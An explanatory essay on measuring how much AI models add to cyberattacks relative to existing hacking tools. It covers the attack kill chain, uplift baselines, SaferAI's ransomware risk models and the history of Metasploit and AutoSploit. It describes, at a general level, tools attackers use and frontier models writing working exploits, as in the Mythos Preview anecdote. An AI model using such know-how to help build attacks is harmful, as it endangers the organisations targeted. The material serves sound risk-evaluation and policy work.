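# Existing hacking tools as the baseline for measuring what AI adds to cyberattacks

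## What attackers can already do without AI

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, damage it or steal from it without the owner's permission. People were doing this with ready-made software long before language models could write code. The *Joint report on publicly available hacking tools* (New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre, 2018), by the cyber security authorities of five countries, describes the use of such tools by everyone from amateurs and organised criminals to hostile states, and notes that even the most sophisticated groups use them. Attackers can also buy malware (software written to do harm) or access to a company's network from other criminals, or pay them to carry out an attack. How much AI adds therefore depends on what the attacker could have used without it.

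A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can use to break the software's security, and an exploit is the code or input that does so. Once a flaw is public, it is called a known vulnerability, and the software's makers usually issue a patch, a fix that protects only users who install it. A zero-day is a flaw the makers do not yet know about, so no patch exists.

### The stages of an attack

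Security specialists usually describe an attack as a sequence. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, borrowed the military term "kill chain" for it. The three worked at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and their chain has seven links:

1. reconnaissance, which means choosing and researching a target
2. weaponisation, which joins an exploit to a remote-control program so that both travel in one file
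3. delivery of that file
4. exploitation, when the exploit sets off the attacker's code
5. installation of the remote-control program
6. command and control, the channel through which the intruder steers the infected machine
7. whatever the attacker came to do

An attacker has to complete every stage of an attack, so a defender who blocks one stage stops that attempt. Help with an easy stage therefore changes little. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers face serious hurdles. They measure how demanding a stage is by the time, effort and knowledge it requires and by how difficult it is to repeat at scale.

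Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders, and their chain mostly assumes the attacker already has an exploit. To compare AI with older tools, it is better to separate out finding a flaw and writing the exploit, and to group some of the later steps together, which gives six stages.

Attackers start with reconnaissance, finding out who works at the target, which of its machines face the internet and what software those machines run. Much of this needs only a web browser. Port scanners such as Nmap list the machines and services that answer on a network, and vulnerability scanners such as Nessus check systems for known weaknesses. Many criminals never pick a particular victim. Medusa, a group that deals in ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for unlocking them), goes after anyone who has left software unpatched. *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory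 from the US cyber security agency (CISA), the FBI and the health department (HHS), puts the number of Medusa's victims at more than 500 by April 2026.

An attacker who wants a new vulnerability next has to find one. The main tool is the fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures. Someone has to write a fuzzing harness, a small program that connects the fuzzer to the code under test. A static analyser looks for flaws in code without running it. Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves equations to find inputs that reach a chosen point in the program.

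Attackers then need an exploit. Many known vulnerabilities already have one, and frameworks such as Metasploit package these ready-made exploits behind a common interface. Medusa shows that a group can exploit new vulnerabilities quickly without writing its own exploits. According to CISA, FBI and HHS, its members use newly announced exploits within 24 hours, and have used some up to a week before the vulnerability became public. The agencies see no indication that the group develops its own exploits, and they have not identified the sources that supply its early ones.

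Attackers can get into a network with or without exploiting a software vulnerability. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) examines the ransomware cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in 2025. In a third of them, the confirmed or suspected way in was a vulnerability, mostly one already public before 2025 and often in a firewall or a gateway that staff use to connect from home. Stolen passwords accounted for 21 per cent of the cases where investigators could identify the route. Other intruders guessed passwords by brute force or placed advertisements for fake copies of common programs. Attackers can also buy access from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access on. The ransomware group Medusa offers brokers between $100 and $1 million.

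Once inside, attackers have to move through the network to the machines that matter. In about half of the Mandiant cases, they ran network scanners such as Advanced IP Scanner. In about 18 per cent they used Mimikatz, a free program that reads the passwords of logged-in users from a Windows machine's memory. In about 85 per cent they moved around with Remote Desktop, which is built into Windows. Better-known attack software was much rarer. Beacon, the remote-control component of the commercial product Cobalt Strike, appeared in about 2 per cent of intrusions, down from 11 per cent a year earlier, and Metasploit appeared in only a handful.

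Despite those low figures, attackers do rely on tools, often the same ones that system administrators use. Medusa's members may even choose remote-access software that the victim already runs, because it attracts less attention. A list of existing hacking tools that includes only the famous ones therefore omits much of what attackers use. The percentages come from one firm's clients, and all of these cases ended in ransomware. Spies who want to stay hidden for years may well use a different mix of tools.

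Attackers also rely largely on ordinary software for the last stage, taking the data. Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected theft in about 77 per cent of the intrusions. In 28 per cent of those thefts the attackers used Rclone, a free program for copying files to cloud storage, and in 26 per cent they used standard file-transfer programs. Medusa's members also use Rclone, then spread their encryption program across the victim's machines with products such as PDQ Deploy, which companies buy to install software on many computers at once. Medusa's developers supply the encryption program, so the affiliates who carry out the attacks do not have to write it.

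### Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes discovery from exploitation, the second and third stages, which discussions of AI and hacking often treat as one. Its example is a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Discovery means finding the line of code that allows this. Exploitation means working out an input that corrupts the memory in a precise way, so that the program crashes on demand or, much more usefully for the attacker, runs code the attacker chooses.

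Older tools also divide into those that find flaws and those that exploit them. A fuzzer typically produces an input that makes a program fail, but doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit the failure. Metasploit holds finished exploits for known flaws, but doesn't find new flaws. Comparing an AI model with "existing tools" therefore means little unless the comparison specifies which job the model is doing.

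Test scores need the same care. Among the benchmarks Epoch AI collected, CyberGym asks a model to write code that crashes a program by triggering one of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far the model gets through a sequence of 16 capabilities that ends in running arbitrary code. A model could therefore do well on CyberGym but badly on ExploitBench. Both benchmarks give the model a description of the flaw, so neither measures its ability to discover one.

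Medusa's record suggests that attackers don't have to be able to find flaws and write exploits themselves, as long as someone else can, although Epoch AI writes that an attacker needs both abilities. A group that waits for flaws to be announced publicly can skip discovery, and one with a supplier can skip exploit writing too. Exploit writing also helps with discovery, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why models that are good at exploits raise fewer false alarms when they search for flaws.

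### Uplift and its baselines

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's success, speed, scale or cost that is due to AI, relative to a stated baseline. The baseline, which researchers also call the counterfactual, is what the attacker could do without the AI. Three baselines are common.

- **Unaided baseline:** a person with neither AI nor specialised hacking tools. Think of a student with a laptop and a web browser.
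- **Tool baseline:** the same person with existing non-AI hacking tools, or those tools running alone. The student now has a vulnerability scanner and Metasploit, or somebody simply leaves a fuzzer running overnight.
- **Hired-service baseline:** the same person buying malware, access or an attack from criminals.

Attackers can sometimes buy a service without money up front. Gunra, another ransomware group, recruits penetration testers (professionals whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses) as access brokers in exchange for a share of the ransoms, according to a CISA notice. Buying access also seems to be getting more common. In a summary of Mandiant's 2026 figures, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that the share of intrusions that began from an earlier compromise rose from 15 to 30 per cent in a year. It connects the rise with the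 growing role of brokers.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two ways AI can help attackers. Capability uplift lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. A gang that already knows how to write a convincing fraudulent email gains throughput if a model writes ten thousand of them, while someone who could not write an exploit without the model gains capability.

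In an experiment, the control group does the task without AI. Whatever the experimenters let that group use is the baseline, even if they don't call it that.

The comparison must also specify the AI system precisely. A model may only answer questions, or it may work as an agent, running commands and tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The software that gives a model tools, instructions and checks is called its scaffold. Researchers often test agents on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string. An agent's scaffold may include Nmap and Metasploit, in which case both sides of the comparison include existing hacking tools.

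### Where the question came from

The comparison with existing tools goes back at least to March 2023, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. OpenAI had hired outside security experts to test whether GPT-4 could help find and exploit vulnerabilities, and whether it improved on current tools for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 "doesn't improve upon existing tools for reconnaissance, vulnerability exploitation, and network navigation", and judged it "less effective than existing tools" for harder work such as finding new vulnerabilities.

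The details behind that verdict already show the split between discovery and exploitation. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to process at once, but it did poorly at building exploits for them. The experts found that it offered no ready-made improvement to social engineering because it struggled with factual tasks such as listing targets, though it drafted realistic messages when given background on a victim. OpenAI also expected the model to lower the cost of some steps of an attack, partly by enhancing existing security tools. All of this rests on expert judgement, and the section neither names the tools the experts had in mind nor gives scores for them or for GPT-4, so nobody could repeat the comparison with a later model and measure the change.

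A more general version of the question arose in a debate over open models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to download and run. Critics warned that criminals would misuse them. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (December 2023) told policymakers in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that the critical issue was marginal risk, meaning how much open models add to the risk that already exists from closed models or from older technology such as search engines. They thought the evidence on this was still quite limited.

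Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst should identify the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

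"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses automated vulnerability detection as its cyber example. It lists fuzzers and Metasploit, which attackers had used for years, as existing risks. The paper reports no known evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models, and notes that defenders could use the same models, for instance to extend the reach of the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz. It rates the marginal risk as low at the time. Using the same procedure, it finds a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent.

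Kapoor and colleagues' "low" rating for marginal risk has limits, some of which they state themselves. It covers only vulnerability detection, and they say malware creation needs its own analysis. It assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools. It also relies on an absence of reported misuse, which is weaker evidence than a head-to-head test of models against fuzzers would have been. Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it includes how defenders respond. If a model helps attackers and defenders equally, it gives attackers uplift but may hardly change the risk to society.

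*Hacking with AI* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, found that language models did not then appear to outperform existing tools at discovering vulnerabilities, and saw the clearest benefit to attackers in social engineering. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) assessed marginal risk at each stage of the kill chain, defining it as threats that AI introduces or amplifies "beyond traditional attack methods". It graded each stage by whether AI had no demonstrated effect there, had worked in research papers, had appeared in real attacks, or was in large-scale use. The grades are useful for seeing where attackers and researchers have tried AI, but they do not record whether it did the job better than the scanner or framework it replaced.

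AI models have become much more capable since these early verdicts. By June 2026, Epoch AI considered Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding vulnerabilities. It also reported that the model often wrote exploits able to run arbitrary code, which earlier models could rarely do.

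## How the choice of baseline changes the measured uplift

Two research teams can test the same AI model on the same attack and report very different uplift because they chose different baselines.

### Four success rates

Suppose people attempt an attack with or without existing hacking tools, T, and with or without an AI model, M. Let Y(T,M) be the share who succeed, where 1 means that they have the thing and 0 that they don't. Y(0,0) is then the success rate of people with neither, Y(1,0) of people with tools only, Y(0,1) of people with AI only, and Y(1,1) of people with both. Three quantities follow:

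- uplift over the unaided person = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)
- uplift over tools = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)
- interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

The two uplifts differ by Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the gain from the tools without any AI. A comparison with the unaided person therefore includes this gain in the uplift attributed to the AI.

The interaction is the gain from AI for people who have tools, Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), minus the gain for people who don't, Y(0,1) − Y(0,0). If it is positive, tools and AI are complements, and each helps more when people also have the other. For example, a model that teaches a beginner to run Metasploit complements Metasploit. If it is negative, they are substitutes, and someone who already has one gains less from the other. A model that only finds bugs a fuzzer would have found is a substitute for the fuzzer.

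Both cases in this table are invented. They differ only in how well people do with tools and AI together.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, Y(0,0) | 5% | 5% |
| Tools only, Y(1,0) | 30% | 30% |
| AI only, Y(0,1) | 20% | 20% |
| Both, Y(1,1) | 60% | 32% |
| Uplift over the unaided person | 55 points | 27 points |
| Uplift over tools | 30 points | 2 points |
| Interaction | +15 points | −13 points |

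In the substitutes case, a team using the unaided baseline would report an uplift of 27 points, but the tools account for 25 of them. A team that withheld the tools from everybody would measure Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), which is 15 points in both cases, so it couldn't tell the two cases apart. Measuring the interaction requires all four groups, which makes the trial large and expensive.

Comparing AI alone with tools alone can also mislead. In both cases the AI alone does 10 points worse than the tools alone, yet in the complements case adding AI doubles the success rate of people who have tools. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in 2023 when it concluded that GPT-4 was less effective than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities. That comparison doesn't show how much GPT-4 could have added for someone already using those tools.

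Researchers often report uplift as a ratio instead of in percentage points, which can change which group appears to gain more. In the complements case, AI quadruples the success rate of people without tools, from 5 to 20 per cent, and only doubles that of people with tools, from 30 to 60 per cent. Measured in points, the people with tools gain more (30 against 15). Points better show how many extra attacks succeed, but a high baseline limits the possible gain. If tools already succeed 95 per cent of the time, AI can add at most 5 points.

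### Which baseline fits which attacker

The argument for using existing tools as the baseline is that real attackers already have them. Free programs such as Metasploit often gain exploits for new vulnerabilities soon after the flaws become public, and a gang can buy other exploits for perhaps $10,000 to $50,000, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). If an AI model gives a gang an exploit it could have downloaded anyway, the gang's attack is no more likely to succeed.

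But people with access to a tool may not be able to use it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only one in five would-be attackers can operate the tools in the complements case. They succeed 30 per cent of the time and the rest 5 per cent, so the group's average success rate with tools freely available is 10 per cent. If an AI model then lets everyone use the tools well enough to succeed 60 per cent of the time, the uplift for the group is 50 points. In a trial that recruited only skilled tool users, the measured uplift would be 30 points.

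Some evidence suggests that AI can supply the missing skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training who asked the model to find a way to run code remotely on other people's machines. They left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Fuzzers and debuggers had been freely available to those engineers for years. But this is an anecdote about professional engineers at an AI company, with no control group and no count of failed attempts, so it is weak evidence of how a teenager or a petty criminal would do.

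The main obstacle for most people may also be something other than skill. Murray and colleagues asked language models to play security experts and estimate how AI would change the number of ransomware gangs. The simulated experts disagreed about whether the main obstacle was technical knowledge or something AI can't provide, such as roughly $1 million in funding, criminal contacts and a willingness to risk prison. If those other obstacles matter most, AI will create few new gangs, and the main question is how much it helps existing gangs, which already have tools.

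The right baseline depends on the attacker. For novices, it lies between what they can do unaided and what they could do with existing tools, depending on how many of them can use the tools. A criminal group has tools and can also hire help, so its baseline should include both. A state agency may have its own specialists and private tools, in which case comparing AI with public software alone would overstate what AI adds.

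Murray and colleagues modelled attackers at five levels, from amateurs to the most capable states. They estimated the largest uplift for amateurs sending phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). For state espionage, they estimated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the damage. The simulated experts predicted that AI could mislead skilled operators and slow them down, and small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large decrease in the estimated damage. The reduction is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. Between those extremes, the team found no clear relation between an attacker's skill and the uplift.

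### Which baseline fits which decision

A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what attackers could do with it that they can't do already. OpenAI sets thresholds for such decisions in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes several of them. The threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The AI research threshold uses researchers' output in 2024 as its baseline. The cyber threshold has no baseline date. It depends on whether the model "removes existing bottlenecks".

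A baseline from a fixed date shows how small gains add up. If each of five successive models adds 4 percentage points to attackers' success rate, a company that compares each model only with the last will never see a gain of more than 4 points, but comparing the fifth with the starting point will show 20. However, attackers now have AI models that did not exist in 2021, so a 2021 baseline would credit a new model with help they could already get elsewhere. A fixed baseline works for measuring how much difference AI as a whole has made, while a decision about releasing one model needs a baseline that includes the models already available.

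Some capability thresholds don't depend on a baseline. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes "High" cyber capability as being able to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A tester can check for either ability without a control group. A model that passes may still give a great deal of uplift to a novice and very little to an intelligence agency that can already do the same.

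OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* separates High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented ones. If a route is completely new, existing tools don't help anyone follow it, so Y(1,0) and Y(0,0) are both zero and the unaided and tool baselines give the same uplift. The distinction has already mattered in practice, because OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced in August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model.

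A company planning its own defences instead has to prepare for Y(1,1), the success rate of attackers who use everything available to them, whether that success is due to AI or to Metasploit.

### How a baseline enters a risk estimate

A success rate counts only people who attempt an attack, and an estimate of harm also needs to know how many attempts there are and how much each success costs. Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, combine these in models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four numbers:

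expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The team first estimates a baseline in which attackers have no AI, or AI too weak to help, then estimates how AI would change each number. The baseline data come mostly from the years before criminals widely used AI, so the attackers in the baseline have the ordinary tools and services of that time.

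The attacker in the worked example is a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million. It rents ransomware from a larger group, breaks in through known vulnerabilities in internet-facing software, and targets companies with 75 to 250 employees. An estimated 10 such gangs each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 per cent chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success, for a total of about $102 million of damage a year.

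The 6.4 per cent comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step, because the gang has to complete them all. The team estimates a 60 per cent chance of getting in, 50 per cent of running malicious code, 70 per cent of gaining administrator rights and 65 per cent of spreading through the network, and gives higher figures for five other steps. It puts scanning for targets and obtaining the exploits and malware at 100 per cent each, since a victim can do almost nothing to stop a gang from downloading or buying what it needs.

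The tool baseline affects the result through that 100 per cent. If the team had instead assumed a gang with no tools and given it a 10 per cent chance of obtaining working exploits and malware (an invented figure), the baseline would have fallen to about $10 million a year. An AI model that supplied the missing exploits and malware would then appear to cause a tenfold rise in damage, even though gangs with ordinary tools were already doing $102 million of damage. Better malware could still matter in the team's model, but its benefit would appear in later steps, such as a higher chance of getting past antivirus software.

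The team's simulated experts then estimated how AI would change the figures. "Late-2025 AI" means AI that matches the best scores then available on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and "benchmark-solving AI" means AI that can do every task in both. The table gives the most likely values for some of the model's inputs.

| | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Benchmark-solving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
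| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Most of these changes are modest, but their effects multiply across the steps. A gang that became 10% more likely to succeed at each of the nine uncertain steps would succeed overall about 2.4 times as often.

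The numbers are rough, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them directly for decisions. Even the baseline is uncertain. The plausible number of gangs ranges from 1 to 40, and three ways of estimating attempts per gang gave 150, 350 and 400 before the team settled on 200. With late-2025 AI, estimates of total yearly damage range from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. Ransomware was the only one of the nine scenarios that human experts also assessed, and the nine who did so expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did.

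Murray and colleagues divide uplift into types that distinguish more effective attacks from more numerous ones. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the baseline probability. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes. It therefore includes people who would never have tried without AI, whom a comparison of success rates misses. Target uplift, for which the team has no formula, is the added ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. In the ransomware models, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies but barely increased the number attacking large ones.

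The team uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes, to work out how much each factor contributes to the uplift. Because the model multiplies its factors, each one's contribution is log(U/B), where B is its baseline value and U its value with AI. If AI doubled the success rate and raised the number of attempts by 41 per cent, the success rate would get two-thirds of the credit. No single factor drove the results across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would need more infrastructure and attract more police attention.

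Ratios like these can't be calculated when the baseline is zero. The team's example is an amateur attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no amateurs attempt this today, the modeller has to guess directly how many would try with AI.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that have kept less skilled attackers out, such as finding a zero-day, which can take months of expert work. They propose tracking the cost of each stage across a representative basket of attacks, much as economists track inflation. They suggest measuring how quickly an AI model, or a person using one, completes an expensive stage compared with a baseline of either human performance or non-AI tools.

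The two suggestions can lead to opposite conclusions. If a stage takes a person a week and a scanner an hour, an AI model that takes an hour saves nearly a week compared with the person but no time compared with the scanner. The stages that require the most time and effort also differ between attackers. Finding a zero-day is a serious bottleneck for an attacker who needs one, but the gang in the SaferAI example uses only known vulnerabilities.

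In a published test by Rodriguez and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, solved 12 of 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest. They judged that AI at the time helped attackers work faster and at larger scale but did not yet enable disruptive change. Current models are far stronger, but a solve rate for any model doesn't show how much effort AI saves, because it doesn't measure how much effort a person with ordinary tools would need for the same challenges.

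### Defenders have the same tools

All of these estimates assume that defences don't change. Murray and colleagues leave out how defenders might respond because they think attackers will probably adopt AI sooner. But defenders can run the same scanners, fuzzers and AI models. Suppose AI raises the success rate of attackers who already use hacking tools from 30 to 60 per cent, and defenders then use AI to halve every attacker's chances. Attackers with AI now succeed 30 per cent of the time, the same as before either side used it. AI still gives them an uplift of 15 points, because without it they would now succeed only 15 per cent of the time.

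Carlini and colleagues expect powerful language models to help defenders more than attackers in the end, because defenders will be able to fix bugs before they release new code. They base this expectation on the history of fuzzers. When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some worried that attackers would find vulnerabilities faster, and attackers did. Fuzzers later became a standard part of defence, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz now use them to test important open-source software. In the short term, Carlini and colleagues think attackers could gain more if AI companies release models carelessly, and they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous" regardless.

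A 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which Murphy and Stone (2025) draw on in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, gives a theoretical reason to expect that order of events. In the model, both sides invest more and more in searching the same software. Attackers benefit at first, because they can use any flaw the defender hasn't found yet. But a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can eventually find them all. Real software keeps changing, and every update can add new flaws.

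The analogy with fuzzers is weaker in other respects. A fuzzer usually gives an attacker only a crash, whereas Anthropic's untrained engineers got a finished exploit. Finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody fixes them, and when Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Part of the delay arose because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid swamping the maintainers.

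Many businesses are also slow to install finished patches. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They argue that many poorly defended companies have escaped attack because there are too few skilled attackers to target them all. They infer this from the large number of vulnerable companies and have no direct count of attackers. If they are right, these companies' past losses are a poor guide to how well they are defended, and AI that replaces skilled labour could expose them to many more attacks without making any single attack better.

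Guo and colleagues also expect attackers to benefit more in the short term and recommend giving defenders early access to new models. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it first released to selected companies and open-source developers. Early access gives the people who write important software time to fix it, but a business that takes months to install updates may still be exposed when attackers get a similar model.

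## How ready-made tools had already lowered the skill needed

People could carry out attacks they didn't understand long before AI could help them. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) describes a widening gap between what people know how to do and what computers let them do. By 1997, security specialists had a mocking name, "script kiddies", for intruders who ran attack programs that more knowledgeable people had written.

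### How an exploit framework divides the work

An expert works out how to exploit a flaw once, then writes the method as a module, a small program in a standard format. The user picks a module that fits the target's software, enters the target's address and chooses a payload, the code that runs on the victim's machine after the exploit works. A payload might run a single command or give the user remote control. The framework combines the module and the payload and sends them to the target, and the user never has to learn what the flaw was.

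The standard format also saves the experts work. Someone who writes a new exploit can reuse existing payloads, and a new payload can work with many old exploits. By 2018 Metasploit had over 1,600 exploits and nearly 500 payloads, according to BlackBerry (2018).

Core Impact and Canvas already offered paying customers something similar to Metasploit, but Metasploit was free and attracted a large community. Rich (2013), in *Shattered Windows*, writes that new public exploits sometimes became Metasploit modules within hours. Rich also recalls "HD Moore's Law", which Josh Corman named in 2011 after Metasploit's creator. It holds that a casual attacker's power grows at the same rate as Metasploit. If so, the tool baseline rises whenever somebody adds a useful module, with or without AI.

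### From SATAN to AutoSploit

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released a free vulnerability scanner called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It probed machines over a network, listed and described their weaknesses, and explained how to fix them. The press reaction was fierce. One newspaper, quoted on the SATAN website's page *Quotes about SATAN*, compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses. Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over the plan to release it.

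Every flaw on SATAN's list was already public. But *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) reported that the information was hard to find and collate, and that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to look. SATAN saved its users that search. It didn't break into anything, so an intruder still needed an exploit, and it ran only on Unix, which few people outside universities and large companies had. Its scans also left obvious traces in the target's logs.

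Metasploit, which Moore began in 2003, supplied the exploits, and some critics thought it went too far. It offered typed commands and an easier graphical interface. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) note in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* that the graphical interface made it hard to attack large numbers of machines, whereas people could easily automate the typed commands. Later products automated more. For example, Cobalt Strike had a "Hail Mary" feature that fired every available exploit at a target in the hope that one would work.

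AutoSploit, released in January 2018, also found the targets. Its pseudonymous author, Vector, told Vice that the user types a search term, such as the name of a web server program. AutoSploit looks up matching machines in Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and runs the Metasploit modules that match the same term against each of them. Its "Hail Mary" option runs all available modules instead. The security expert Richard Bejtlich predicted that the release would end badly, and objected that nobody had a legitimate reason to put mass exploitation "within the reach of script kiddies".

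Others thought the tool changed very little. Ars Technica's *Threat or menace?* described just over 400 lines of code that did nothing a few shorter scripts couldn't do better. In SecurityWeek's *AutoSploit*, one specialist predicted a rash of attacks on internet-connected devices, while Jarno Niemela of the security company F-Secure, whose son had learned Metasploit at ten, said the tool made something very easy slightly easier. These articles appeared soon after the release, so they can't show whether attacks rose.

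### Did the tools increase attacks?

Howard's (1998) *Security Incidents on the Internet* allows a rough comparison of reported incidents before and after SATAN's release. It covers 4,299 incidents that organisations reported to the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that helps victims of attacks. Reports had been growing by 41 to 62 per cent a year, but fell slightly between 1994 and 1995, the year SATAN was released. Only 2.6 per cent of the incidents mention a scanner. These figures are hard to reconcile with press coverage that compared SATAN to rifles and rocket launchers, but the data end less than nine months after the release, and only 18 per cent of the records mention any tool.

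Attack scripts had a clearer effect. In March 1997 a researcher published a flaw in some email servers that used the IMAP protocol, along with a fix. CERT issued a warning in April, and the first known script to exploit the flaw appeared on 1 May. *Network Attack Trend Analysis* (Rowland, 1997) gives figures from two security companies that monitored customers' networks for such attacks. The companies detected none in May and very few in June. After scripts spread widely on hacking mailing lists in late June, the companies detected 285 attempts between July and September.

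This timing suggests that the wide distribution of easy scripts mattered more than the announcement of the flaw, or even the existence of the first script. The timing isn't proof, because the same discussions that spread the scripts also drew attention to the flaw. None of the attacks in the five-month study compromised a customer's system.

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) found a similar pattern in actual intrusions, using incidents reported to CERT between 1996 and 1999. One of the flaws it studied was in phf, a web program for looking up contact details. The flaw and its fix became public in February 1996, and the first known script for exploiting it appeared in June. Reported intrusions rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998.

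The phf flaw could be exploited simply by requesting a specially written web address, so the script replaced very little skill. The flaw let an attacker run any command, but the script only downloaded the password file. Most reported intruders took only that file, which fits the idea that they ran the script without understanding it.

However, Arbaugh and colleagues chose the three flaws with the most reported incidents, so their study could not include a flaw that had a script but attracted no attackers. Their data also depend on victims reporting attacks, and the researchers warn that victims lose interest in reporting attacks that use an old flaw.

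Ramirez-Silva and Dacier looked for Metasploit attacks in four years of records from honeypots, decoy systems that log whatever attackers send them. The records came from about 50 installations in 30 countries. The researchers first ran Metasploit's attacks against one of their own honeypots to learn what traces each left, then searched the records for similar traces. About 19,000 groups of recorded attacks matched, but many probably came from other tools that behaved in the same way.

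To remove those, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier kept only the groups whose activity peaked within five days of the matching module's release, which left about 700. Attacks in these groups peaked the day after release and had mostly stopped a day or two later. The researchers had expected script kiddies to produce a slower decline as word spread over days or weeks. They concluded that the attackers were more likely organised people who watched for new modules and probably controlled many hijacked machines.

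Part of this result comes from their filter, which would have excluded a module whose use grew slowly and peaked a month later, as it might if beginners were adopting it. But the filter would have kept a module that peaked on the second day and then faded over several weeks, and that pattern didn't appear either. Some attacks began before the official release, so the published module can't have caused them. The total number of attacks was also fairly small, although these simple decoys mostly catch people who scan much of the internet.

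Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) made a much larger comparison in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, a paper on predicting which flaws attackers will use. They studied 25,159 vulnerabilities that became public between June 2016 and June 2018. They checked whether each had exploit code in a public database or a module in Metasploit or either of two commercial frameworks. They also checked whether security companies had seen attackers exploit each one within a year.

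| | Vulnerabilities | Exploited within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With published exploit code | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With a framework module | 283 | 37.1% |
| In Microsoft products | 1,333 | 21.2% |

Attackers were thus ten times as likely to use a vulnerability with a module as an average one. Much of that difference could come from the software, since a flaw in a popular product attracts both module writers and attackers. Jacobs and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of exploitation when the others stay the same. A module multiplied the odds by about 7.4 (a coefficient of 2.00), which would raise a 5 per cent chance of exploitation to 28 per cent. Published exploit code multiplied the odds by about 4.5, and being in a Microsoft product by about 11.5.

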